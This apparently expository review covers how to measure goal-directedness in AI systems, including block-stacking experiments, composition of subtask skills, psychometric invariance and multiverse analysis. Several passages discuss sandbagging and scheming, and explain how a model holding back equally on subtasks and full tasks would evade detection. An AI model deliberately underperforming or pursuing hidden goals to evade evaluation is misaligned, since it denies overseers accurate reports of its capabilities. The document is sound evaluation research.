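Before scoring the real system, evaluators can test the score on policies whose place on the scale is obvious, such as one that acts randomly, one that never moves and one that wanders without a destination. If the wandering policy scores as high as one that reaches the goal, the baseline is too weak or the classifier is measuring the wrong thing. This could easily happen with a classifier that mainly detects whether a policy stays still.

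The distance between the baseline and the upper reference should be large compared with the noise in the returns. If it isn't, a harder environment will help more than reporting the score to more decimal places. The raw returns should be reported along with the score so that readers can recalculate it with a different baseline. For example, if system A earned 70, with an upper reference of 80 and a baseline of 68, readers can work out that its score would be 0.67 with a baseline of 50.

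## Estimating the best score a system could reach

If the upper reference is the true optimum, no system can beat it, but a low score could mean either that the system lacks skill or that it isn't using the skill it has.

When the task is to build the tallest two-block tower from three blocks, random stacking averages 15 cm and the best choice averages 16.25 cm. Suppose two language models both average 15.75 cm, so both score 0.75/1.25 = 0.60 against the optimum. The first model is poor at judging heights, and 15.75 cm is the best it can do. The second could find the tallest blocks every time if it measured them carefully, but it usually measures each block only once. If the upper reference is instead the best each model could do with its own skills, the first model scores 1.00 and the second still scores 0.60.

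Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a measure of goal-directedness must distinguish such cases, and Arghal and colleagues call capability a confounder of behavioural scores for the same reason. Capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD) therefore uses the best score that the system itself could reach as its upper reference. Everitt and colleagues estimate this score from how well the system performs each part of the task separately.

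### How the block-building experiment works

A model can measure each block any number of times. Each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. With blocks of 8.0 and 7.5 cm, one reading of each gives the wrong order 32% of the time. Averaging four readings of each reduces this to 18%, and averaging sixteen reduces it to 3%.

The researchers set four composite tasks and tested the skills that each one needs in separate subtasks:

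| Composite task | What the model has to do | Skills tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Measuring |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Generating, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, and also build the towers | Generating, evaluating, choosing, building |
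| Combined | Do the same, but without knowing the heights | All five |

Five blocks can form two towers in 15 ways, so finding the best arrangement takes some patience. In Plan and Execute, each action also has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each status update has a 20% chance of containing an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

In the measuring subtask, the model estimates the height of one block, and the researchers record its error. To test generating, they keep asking for another arrangement and count how many the model finds. To test evaluating, they record its errors in working out a tower's height. For choosing and building, they count how many blocks must switch towers to turn the model's arrangement into the right one.

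A simulation then combines these results. For the Combined task, each round has five steps:

1. Take the true heights of a set of blocks, and add to each an error drawn from the model's measuring results.
2. Draw the number of arrangements that the model found in one of its generating runs, and create that many at random.
3. Work out the height of the lower tower in each arrangement, add an error drawn from the evaluating results, and pick the arrangement that seems best.
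4. Misplace as many blocks as the model did in one of its choosing runs, and then as many as it did in one of its building runs.
5. Record the true height of the lower tower.

For Information Gathering, only the measuring errors need to be simulated. Suppose the blocks in one round are 9.0, 8.6 and 8.2 cm high, and the errors are −0.1, −0.3 and +0.4 cm. The estimates are then 8.9, 8.3 and 8.6 cm, so the simulated model leaves out the block that is actually 8.6 cm high and builds a tower of 17.2 cm instead of 17.6 cm. The average over 10,000 rounds is the upper reference. The real runs used 30 random seeds for each model on every task and subtask, with 3, 4 and 5 blocks.

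### What the early-2025 models did

All eight models took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. This doesn't by itself show a lack of effort, because a model can build a tall tower without knowing exactly how short the short blocks are. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, then measured the two that seemed tallest three more times each, and built the best possible tower.

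But most models' towers weren't the best possible. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but didn't. One reading was 11.32 cm, taller than any block in the experiment, and the final arrangement was suboptimal.

Training may explain some of this. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) finds that agents explore too little and attributes this to the usual practice of training them to finish tasks in few interactions.

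Most models fell short of full goal-directedness (GD). Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the two tasks that involve measuring was small enough to be noise. Both also had very high GD on Plan and Execute because they built as accurately there as in the separate building test, even though they didn't solve the task perfectly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in the separate test but did no better than the other models on the full task, which lowered their GD.

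Everitt and colleagues wonder whether building holds up better than measuring because models become less impatient towards the end of a task. A simpler explanation may be that building has a clear end point, whereas a model has to decide for itself when it has measured enough.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is relevant to whether such scores can be used to compare systems. Prompts had only a modest effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on Information Gathering when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it remained far below its upper reference. The researchers tested these prompts on only one model and one task, so other models may respond differently.

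The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's responses, so the results don't include them. Most leading models now reason this way, so the findings may no longer hold.

### A worked example

Suppose a task has two steps, and a model succeeds at one 90% of the time and at the other 80% of the time in separate tests. If the steps are independent, a model that fully used these skills would complete the task 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. Random actions succeed 10% of the time, and the model actually succeeds 60% of the time. Its score is

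GD = (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.72 − 0.10) = 0.81

Against perfect play, it would be 0.56.

If the model makes less effort in the separate tests and succeeds only 80% and 70% of the time, the predicted success rate falls to 56% and GD rises to 0.50/0.46 = 1.09. A GD above 1 at least reveals that the prediction is too low. But if the separate success rates were 80% and 75%, the prediction would be 60% and GD exactly 1.00, so a model that holds back equally everywhere looks fully goal-directed.

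The predicted 72% is also subject to chance, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points from 30 runs of each subtask. An upper reference of 64% would give a GD of 0.93, and one of 80% would give 0.71. Running more simulations wouldn't reduce this error, because they all draw on the same 30 runs. Everitt and colleagues calculate their 95% confidence intervals by resampling the simulated returns rather than the subtask results, so the intervals seem to leave this error out.

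### Independence, and other reasons for a drop

Multiplying success rates assumes that the model succeeds at each step as often within the task as in a separate test, and that success at one step is independent of success at the other. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states these two assumptions separately. GD counts a drop in a step's success rate as a lack of goal-directedness, which is valid only if the steps are independent and the drop has no other cause.

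In the worked example, dependence between the steps doesn't matter much. The model could complete both steps between 70% and 80% of the time, depending on how much the failures overlap, which gives a GD between 0.83 and 0.71. Dependence matters more in longer tasks. With ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, the predicted success rate is 35% if the steps are independent and 90% if all the failures fall in the same runs. If a model actually succeeds 30% of the time and random play never does, its GD is 0.86 under the first assumption and 0.33 under the second.

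Steps can also get harder for reasons unrelated to effort. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), language models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but by the fifteenth turn even the best model in the main comparison had made an error in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, 86% of runs would still have been free of errors. When the researchers inserted wrong answers into the history, the models made even more mistakes, though models that reasoned before answering didn't show this effect. For a model that does show it, an upper reference based on separate tests would be too high, and the model's GD would be too low.

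Everitt and colleagues tested a related explanation, that models do worse in long conversations. They led the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation, and the models usually did better than on the composite task, though Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings. Conversation length is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. But the researchers also told the models what to do at each stage, so the test can't distinguish low effort from poor planning.

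Models can also perform better when tasks are combined. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning models on 250 pairs of unrelated maths questions, and most of the models didn't follow the multiplication rule. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned for longer on a squaring question than on a longer question that included it, but was less accurate. A GD calculated from results like these would be above 1.

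### Knowing how the skills combine

The simulation also has to combine the skills in a sensible way. It assumes, for instance, that a model estimates every block as accurately as in the measuring subtask. A model with the same skill can do better by measuring the likely winners more often, as Gemini 1.5 Pro did with its four blocks. The simulated return is therefore what one natural strategy would achieve, which may be less than the best possible.

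A similar method shows how much this can matter. It estimates how often agents complete difficult tasks by dividing a task into milestones and multiplying the success rates for each milestone. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested it on ten tasks with 100 runs each. When a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, nine of the ten true success rates fell within the method's confidence intervals. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten fell outside. The method underestimated the success rate because agents could reach the answer by routes that the milestones didn't include.

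If the two-step model in the worked example could reach 85% by another route, its GD would be 0.67 instead of 0.81. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) adds that the starting states prepared for each milestone may differ from the states an agent reaches by itself. Evaluators can reduce this difference by starting later subtasks from states that the system reached in its own runs.

The model must also understand how the parts fit together, because otherwise a low score may reflect poor planning. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea. However, in the three tasks with two towers, all the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The researchers attribute this to the models' understanding of the task, but failing to look for a better answer could also reflect a lack of goal-directedness, in which case the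 hint raised the scores.

### Do short tasks bring out full effort?

In defining GD, Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks need less goal-directedness than the composite task. They argue that otherwise models would either have full GD or fall short only because of the longer conversation, and neither is the case. This shows that models use more of their skill in the subtasks than in the full task, but not that they use all of it in the subtasks.

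The measuring subtask probably doesn't measure capability alone. Models can take as many readings as they like without penalty, and the average of 100 readings of an 8 cm block is typically within about 0.08 cm of the true height. Any model that can calculate an average could therefore estimate heights almost perfectly. But in one run of the subtask, Gemini 1.5 Flash stopped after three readings and was wrong by 0.20 cm. If the number of readings reflects goal-directedness, as the researchers assume when they compare it with GD, then accuracy depends on goal-directedness as well as capability. For models that stop early, the upper reference is probably too low and GD too high.

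A model might also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Psychologists look for this in people with forced-choice tests, since someone who scores well below chance must know the right answers in order to avoid them. But in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small language models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so this method could easily miss their sandbagging.

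It seems better to try to raise subtask performance directly. In the measuring subtask, an evaluator could require 20 readings and see whether the error falls. Guidelines from METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommend a broader approach in which the evaluator makes some basic improvements to how the model is run, then looks at the remaining failures and judges which ones more work would easily fix. This estimates what the model could do with moderate help, without the evaluator having to provide all of it.

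### How finely to divide the task

Most tasks can be divided in more than one way, and the division affects the score. Suppose a task has three steps, and a model succeeds at each 90% of the time in separate tests. It completes the first two together 75% of the time and the whole task 60% of the time. Random play succeeds 10% of the time.

| What the evaluator tests separately | Predicted success | GD |
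|---|---|---|
| Each of the three steps | 73% | 0.79 |
| The first two steps together, and the last one | 67.5% | 0.87 |
| The whole task | 60% | 1.00 |

A coarse division hides any loss within a subtask. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model that is fully goal-directed on one division may not be on another. But if the subtasks are as small as typing one command, nearly all the difficulty is in combining them, and a low score may only show that the model can't plan. The best division is probably the finest one whose parts the system clearly knows how to combine.

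Many tasks don't divide naturally into parts. For these, the researchers assume that goal-directedness is a stable property of a model, so that its scores on block-building give some evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. They would like to test this assumption on hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

### Saturation and scheming

*GDM paper*, a forum discussion of the experiment, objects that the benchmark was already close to saturated. It puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and even GPT-4 above 70%. One commenter agrees and finds it interesting that the researchers emphasise how far models are from the maximum.

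The objection is fair for these tasks, which involve at most five blocks and which the researchers call modest. But a GD near 1 means only that a model does about as well as its subtask results predict, not that it has solved the task. The same model could score lower on a harder task. The 95% figure is also hard to reconcile with the prompt experiment, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed far below its upper reference, so there was probably still some room for improvement on Information Gathering.

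One objection in the same discussion is that the score probably reveals little about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. Scheming would seem to need a different kind of goal-directedness, with more reasoning about which intermediate steps serve a distant goal. Everitt and colleagues reply in effect that excessive goal-directedness is worth tracking because it is a prerequisite for using harmful means to reach a long-term goal. That seems right in general, but their experiment measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A low score isn't reassuring, because a model that stacks blocks carelessly when prompted could still persistently pursue a goal it learned in training.

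According to the discussion, GD is more promising as a way to detect models that aren't trying, since an unexpectedly low score could be a sign of sandbagging. This would work for a model that does well on the subtasks and then holds back on the full task, but it would miss one that holds back on both.

### Evidence from 2026 models

Nobody seems to have directly replicated this work on 2026 models, but several newer studies address related questions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how language-model agents fail, concludes that skill at the parts of a task doesn't reliably lead to success at the whole. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) gives GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 scores of only about 62 out of 100 for gathering the evidence a task requires. Without a separate test of that skill, we can't tell whether the models were unable to find the evidence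 or didn't search thoroughly enough.

*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller et al., 2026) is the closest study to a follow-up. It selected questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three and put several of them in one prompt. With ten difficult science questions at once, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. If its accuracy on single questions was close to 100%, and the baseline is guessing among four answers, this corresponds to a GD of about 0.9.

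The models also reasoned less about each question as the number of questions grew, although most responses used less than a quarter of the available space. They typically gave a question in a group of ten about 29% of the reasoning they gave it when it was asked alone. They still answered easy questions correctly, but often failed those that needed long reasoning. This resembles the drop in measurements in the block experiment.

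Li and colleagues explain it as a failure to budget reasoning across tasks, without appealing to motivation. Under the definition behind GD, a model that leaves useful resources unused is not fully goal-directed, whatever the reason. So a low GD can be correct even if words like "impatient" or "unwilling" misdescribe its cause.

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested persistence by asking for many units of fairly easy work, such as 100 matching items from a collection of code. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many tasks with a target of 50 items, but only three of nine in each condition with a target of 100.

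Giving up early doesn't seem to be the main cause. In separate tests with GPT models, agents still repeated work and failed at large targets when software stopped them from finishing too soon. When the software also tracked what they had submitted, success rose to between 69% and 78%. To turn these results into a GD, an evaluator would have to test record-keeping separately. If the agents keep poor records even when that is their only task, the upper reference should be lower, and their failures at 100 items count less against their goal-directedness.

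## Comparing scores between systems

Suppose one evaluator reports that coding agent A scores 5 nats for getting programs to pass their tests, and another reports that agent B scores 3. Both used MEG, which measures how much better the goal predicts an agent's behaviour than guessing does. Saying that A is more goal-directed than B has a clear meaning only if the evaluators made the same choices. Suppose also that their choices differed, and that each difference raised A's score relative to B's.

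| Choice | Agent A | Agent B | Why this favours A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 30 decisions per task | 10 decisions per task | More decisions can contribute evidence |
| Outcome variable | Number of tests passed | Whether all tests pass | A finer variable never gives a lower score |
| Action set | 20 commands | 2 commands | Guessing among 20 commands is easier to beat |
| Goal class | Best of 50 goals | The stated goal | More goals have a chance to fit by luck |
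| Baseline policy | Random commands | A simple script | Random commands are easier to beat |

If B had scored higher despite these disadvantages, the comparison would still have been informative. But B scored lower, so the gap may come entirely from the measurement.

Capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD) uses each system's own best return as its upper reference, so the reference value can differ between systems. To compare scores, evaluators need to estimate that return the same way for every system, with the same subtasks, number of runs and hints, if any. They also need to use the same baseline, because when the upper references differ, changing the baseline alone can reverse the systems' ranking.

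### Larger tasks allow higher scores

The maximum MEG score is the sum of the maximums for each decision, so it is 10 × ln 2 = 6.93 nats for ten two-way choices and 10 × ln 4 = 13.86 nats for ten four-way choices. A system that picks the one right action in 82% of the four-way choices scores 7.17 nats, more than a system that makes all ten two-way choices perfectly.

If the score measures evidence of a goal, it is reasonable for it to be higher in a larger decision problem, which, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, offers more opportunity to see such evidence. But strong evidence that a system has a goal doesn't mean the system pursues it strongly. A thousand flips of a slightly biased coin can be more convincing evidence of bias than ten flips of a heavily biased one.

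Evaluators could try to make the scores comparable by dividing by the ceiling, dividing by the number of decisions, or comparing only ranks.

| Task and system | MEG (nats) | Divided by ceiling | Divided by decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten two-way choices, all correct | 6.93 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Twenty two-way choices, all correct | 13.86 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Ten four-way choices, all correct | 13.86 | 1.00 | 1.39 |
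| Ten four-way choices, 82% correct | 7.17 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Two two-way choices, three of four routes lead to cheese, always the same successful route | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Dividing by the ceiling comes closest to what most people would mean by a degree of goal-directedness, but it ignores how much evidence there is. A system that chooses correctly once between two options also gets 1.00, although a system that always picks the same option would do as well half the time.

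It also penalises tasks with several good routes, as the last row shows. Dividing by the score of an optimal policy would give that mouse 1.00. (A mouse that always goes to the one empty bowl gets the highest score in this task, because MEG scores avoiding cheese the same way as seeking it.) However, an optimal policy scores close to zero when nearly every action achieves the goal, so small errors in the estimate could change the ratio a lot.

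Dividing by the number of decisions removes the effect of a task's length, but not the effect of how many options each decision offers. The result also depends on what counts as a decision. An evaluator could describe a four-way choice as a choice between two pairs followed by a choice within the chosen pair. A perfect system would still score 1.39 nats in total, but its average per decision would fall from 1.39 to 0.69. For a language model, counting tokens instead of commands could change the average by a large factor.

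If all the systems do the same task, neither kind of division affects their ranks. But ranks don't show how large the gaps are, and there is little reason to calculate MEG just to get ranks. For a single task and a stated goal, MEG ranks systems that beat random play in the same order as average utility, which is much easier to calculate.

Rankings from several tasks may not combine into one order. If three tasks rank the systems as A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two tasks out of three.

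It seems best to report the raw score alongside the number of decisions, the ceiling and the score of an optimal policy, so that readers can calculate the ratio that suits their question.

### Does the score mean the same thing for each system?

Two systems can take exactly the same test without the score meaning the same thing for both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot's arm, where it may show a number although the robot has no pulse. Psychologists call the property that rules this out measurement invariance. In a definition that Meredith gave in 1993, a test is invariant for a group g if

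F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the trait, y is a level of the trait and F is the probability distribution of scores. The equation requires that test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to.

In practice, researchers usually assume that each item on a test follows a straight line:

item score = α + λ × trait + noise

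The intercept α is the average score when the trait is at zero, and the loading λ is how much the score rises with the trait. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* distinguishes three levels of invariance. Configural invariance requires the same items to measure the trait in every group, metric invariance adds equal loadings, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. Without configural invariance, researchers can't compare scores between groups at all, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*.

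Suppose an evaluator gives the same mazes to a text-only language model, an agent that can also run programs, and a small policy trained by reinforcement learning. The text-only model has to find its way by reasoning and may fail on large mazes because it misreads them. The agent writes a short program that finds the shortest path. All its moves then follow from one decision, so thirty correct moves are hardly more evidence of a goal than one, but MEG counts every move. The small policy may just be going to the corner where the goal usually was in training.

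The same mazes therefore test reading in one system, the decision to write a program in another, and the effects of training in the third. That makes even configural invariance doubtful. If it did hold, differences in loadings and intercepts could still put the systems in the wrong order. The figures in this table are invented, and the trait runs from 0 to 1.

| System | Intercept | Loading | Share of optimal moves | Implied goal-directedness |
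|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Tool-using agent | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| Small trained policy | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The tool-using agent makes the most optimal moves but is the least goal-directed, because its program would find the path even if the agent had only a very weak preference for reaching the goal.

Estimating loadings normally takes a large sample from each group, and it isn't clear what such a sample would be for AI systems. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 language models, but many derive from a few originals.

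AI researchers can, however, alter a system and test it again. For example, an evaluator could alter all three systems so that they head for a different square in half of the runs. If the score for the original square fell much further for one system than for the others, the loadings would probably differ.

Invariance can fail even between language models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared models that answered questionnaires in place of particular people. Gemma-4-31B-it and Qwen 3.5 Plus differed significantly in the loadings of at most five items, and in one condition they differed in none. gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4-Flash differed significantly in the loadings of 18 to 23 items.

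*GYROval* (2026) describes a study by Meyer and colleagues that gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. People who agree with statements expressing a trait usually disagree with statements expressing its opposite, so their responses to the two are negatively correlated (−0.69 to −0.82). For the models, the correlation was positive (+0.61 to +0.81). General response habits, such as agreeing with everything, accounted for 81–90% of the variation among models and 9–16% among people.

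These results come from questionnaires. Behavioural tests may do better, but they can have a similar problem. Sühr and colleagues illustrate it with MMLU, a widely used knowledge test with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on law can raise a model's average score a lot without making the model more intelligent in general. Likewise, practice in mazes could raise a maze-based score without making a system pursue goals more strongly elsewhere.

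*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends checking tests of AI dispositions for invariance across models, languages, domains and deployment settings. But full invariance may be too strict a requirement. *GYROval* points out that researchers dispute it even for comparisons between cultures, and that one well-known index of human values doesn't meet it across countries. A more modest requirement would be that the score predicts the same thing in each kind of system, such as how long the system will persist at an unfamiliar task.

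### Stable rankings in one family of tasks

Everitt and colleagues found similar rankings of the models on their four block-building tasks, which is good evidence that the order wasn't a quirk of one task. But three of the tasks use the same tests of how well a model generates, evaluates and chooses arrangements. If those tests underestimate a model's ability, its goal-directedness score will be too high on all three.

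How persistently models rebuilt a falling tower also matched the GD order, except for the three Gemini models among the eight tested. The median number of measurements models took in the height-estimation task matched the order except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The trend was much weaker for the mean, because the weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop. Both measures come from tasks with blocks, so they don't show that the order holds in other kinds of tasks.

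A stable order could also result from differences in the models' size and amount of training, which Sühr and colleagues warn may make scores on different benchmarks correlate. Everitt and colleagues show that GD is only weakly related to task performance, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Scores can change even when the ranking of systems stays the same. When researchers recreated two well-known image-recognition tests, models kept their ranks but their accuracy changed considerably. Sühr and colleagues add that such rankings are stable only for models trained on the same data. Companies train their language models on different data, so a ranking from tasks with blocks may not hold for managing email or writing software.

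### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, even with perfectly matched tests. In their view, a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, not how much of some property the system has. They support this with cases where the answer seems to depend on the evaluator.

In a grid without cheese, every mouse scores 0, which is also the maximum possible score there. We therefore can't tell from a tie at 0 which mouse wants cheese more.

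The black hole, which swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, also gives a score of 0 if both moves have the same average utility. MacDermott and colleagues prove their rule about zero scores only for goals with no causal path from the system's actions. The black hole may have such a path, since the move can affect where the mouse is when the hole swallows it. But the proof needs only equal average utilities, so it also covers this case.

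Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the verdict depends on how the evaluator describes the situation, and their point is stronger than their example suggests. Suppose that going left gets the mouse into the hole a second sooner, and that one evaluator's utility function includes a tiny bonus for arriving early. A mouse that always goes left then scores the maximum of 0.69 nats, however small the bonus, because MEG ignores the scale of utilities, whereas it scores 0 without the bonus. A very small difference between utility functions can therefore change the score from the minimum to the maximum.

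MEG gives a definite score for each utility function, but the evaluator has to say which one they used. It would also help to report the gap between the best and worst average utility that any policy can reach, since a tiny gap would show readers that the choice of policy barely affects average utility, even when the score is high.

### Which cheese does the mouse want?

Goals can also be more or less specific. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether cream cheese would do, and whether it just wants to stop being hungry. They see no general way to decide between such descriptions.

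We can decide between some of them by observing behaviour. Suppose a mouse chooses between cheddar and nothing in half of the runs, and between cheddar and mozzarella in the other half. The table gives the MEG of two mice for two goals, in nats.

| Mouse | Goal: any cheese | Goal: cheddar |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheddar | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Takes any cheese over nothing, and either kind equally often | 0.35 | 0.13 |

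The more specific goal scores higher than the other for the first mouse and lower for the second. If every run had offered cheddar or nothing, both goals would have scored 0.69 for both mice, and the evaluator could not have told which goal fit either mouse better.

Some ties between candidate goals will remain, because there is always a more specific goal that no experiment has tested. These ties matter only if the goals would lead to different behaviour in situations someone cares about. An evaluator can therefore choose tests that suit the intended use, and stop when the remaining goals would all lead to the same behaviour in that use.

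### Two mice and one piece of cheese

In Rajcic and Søgaard's last case, two mice share a grid. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the other's move depends on what it expects the first to do. If one mouse turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. They argue that this circularity breaks the causal model behind MEG, and that methods for solving such games soon become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

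MEG avoids the circularity of calculating what two rational mice should do, because the evaluator can treat one mouse as part of the other's environment. Suppose a large mouse always goes to the cheese and bites any mouse it finds there, and a small mouse has learned to go the other way. The small mouse scores 0 for getting cheese, since it can't get any whatever it does. It scores 0.69 for a goal in which avoiding bites matters more than getting cheese. When the small mouse is alone, it goes to the cheese and scores 0.69 for both goals.

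To compare two small mice, the evaluator therefore has to test both with the same large mouse. The evaluator also has to keep the large mouse's policy fixed, because calculating MEG involves trying out other policies for the small mouse. If the large mouse learned from those trials, the environment would change during the measurement.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this is a serious limitation for AI agents that keep adapting to each other. In their algorithms, MacDermott and colleagues also assume that the system can observe everything that affects what happens next. This is rarely true when other agents have hidden plans.

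Rajcic and Søgaard suggest studying how goal-directed behaviour develops in simulations with many agents. That could be useful, but whoever builds the simulation still has to choose the environments and decide what counts as persistence.

### Living with a relative score

Rajcic and Søgaard are still open to using the measures as helpful heuristics, provided that researchers state their assumptions clearly and apply the measures only where appropriate. In practice, this is close to the view that a relative score is usable when the evaluator states the choices behind it.

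Dennett also discusses the worry that goals exist only in the eye of the beholder. In a passage quoted in *The intentional stance*, a Lancaster University course page, he imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone, without thinking of them as having beliefs. Dennett argues that the Martians would still miss objective patterns in human behaviour that are visible only to someone who takes the intentional stance.

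Dennett's reply may not be enough for arguments about AI risk. *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a forum post about the intentional stance, accepts the reply as an account of how people think about agency, but not as a foundation for those arguments. They need further support, such as evidence about how a system works inside or how training shapes it. The post also considers requiring the goal to predict behaviour in new kinds of situations, a requirement that seems sensible.

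### What internal evidence can add

Evidence about a system's internals could narrow the evaluator's choices. For example, if researchers knew which features of a maze a network represents, they could limit the goal class to those features. MacDermott and colleagues hope to compute MEG for utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input.

Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical because different systems may implement the same goal in different ways, and a goal may lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow can be seeking cheese without representing cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. Classifiers trained to identify a network's task from its weights did no better than chance.

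The choice of raw weights may partly explain this. Swapping two hidden units in a network changes the list of weights but not what the network does. Researchers can avoid this problem by reading the activations of a single trained model, as Arghal and colleagues did with GPT-OSS-20B in their maze experiment. They recorded activations just before and just after the model reasoned. A small neural network called a probe then used these activations to predict what each square held, and its predictions formed the reconstructed map of the maze.

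The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On grids 11 squares wide, it identified 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. It placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but often missed walls. The probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

Another probe was used to predict the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before reasoning and 66.5% using activations from after. But its best result for the first five moves together, 7.3%, came from activations before reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's focus from the layout of the maze to the next move.

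The baseline for the plan results is random guessing, which would get five moves right 0.1% of the time. That is too easy to beat, because routes often continue in one direction for several steps. A probe that had only learned common routes would also beat it.

An evaluator could use the decoded map, an estimate of how the model represents the maze, as a new upper reference and measure how often the model's moves were optimal on it. If the map captured the model's beliefs well, more moves should be optimal on the map than in the real maze. However, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the map, compared with 87% in the real maze. The averages imply that on the smallest grids, about 8.5% of moves were optimal only in the real maze and 1.3% only on the map. On the largest grids, both figures were about 13%. The decoded map therefore explains some errors, but overall it doesn't predict the model's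 moves better than the real maze does.

Arghal and colleagues think this is because they used only the most likely position for the model and for the goal. When they allowed three, five or ten candidate positions, the share of optimal moves rose above the figure for the real maze. But if a move counts as optimal whenever it suits any of the candidates, adding candidates cannot lower the share, just as enlarging a goal class cannot lower unknown-utility MEG. Scoring random moves the same way would show how much of the rise comes from this looser definition of optimal.

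They also tested whether the model uses the information that the probes read, by replacing some of its activations with those from a maze in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing the activations in one layer never changed the chosen move in 456 runs. Replacing them in all layers at once did change it, at least for activations at the text of the maze or just before the answer. This shows that the information reaches the model's decision, but not that the decision depends on the particular activations used to build the probe's map.

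Using internal evidence also adds choices, including the layer, the type of probe and the number of candidate positions. These results come from one model, and many companies don't give outside evaluators access to activations. Comparing two models relative to their own internal representations of the maze would require equally accurate probes for both. Otherwise, one model could appear more goal-directed just because its probe recovered its representation more accurately.

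## Checking how far a score depends on these choices

An evaluator can find out how much a conclusion depends on the specification by computing the score under every reasonable one. Psychologists do this for their data-preparation choices and call it multiverse analysis. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced the method by reanalysing a study of fertility and religiosity. The original researchers had reported that single women were less religious if they were at a fertile point in their cycle, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012).

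The researchers made five decisions to get this result, such as which days count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating one person counts as single. Steegen et al. listed two to five reasonable options for each decision, which gave 180 combinations. They dropped 60 inconsistent ones and ran the analysis with each of the other 120, only seven of which gave a significant result.

A goal-directedness score involves at least four such decisions: the environment set, the goal class, the baseline policy and the upper reference. The same method works as follows:

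1. Write down the claim in a form that is either true or false in a single specification, such as "A scores higher than B".
2. List the defensible options for each choice, with a reason for each, before seeing any results.
3. Drop combinations that make no sense, such as a baseline that does as well as the upper reference.
4. Add control policies whose place on the scale is obvious.
5. Score every system and control under every remaining combination, and repeat some of the runs unchanged.
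6. Report the range of scores, how often the claim holds, and which choices make it fail.

The second step is the hardest, because someone has to decide which options are defensible. Steegen et al. took most of theirs from earlier papers by the researchers whose study they were reanalysing, who had therefore already treated those options as reasonable. Evaluators can similarly use baselines and environments from published work. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) warns that researchers can still add or omit options selectively, and recommends collecting them from many people.

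Fixing the list in advance also helps. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI analysts assigned different personas studied the same question about immigration and welfare, and tended to make choices that supported their persona's beliefs. An evaluator who has already seen that A beats B in one environment set may likewise find reasons to prefer that set.

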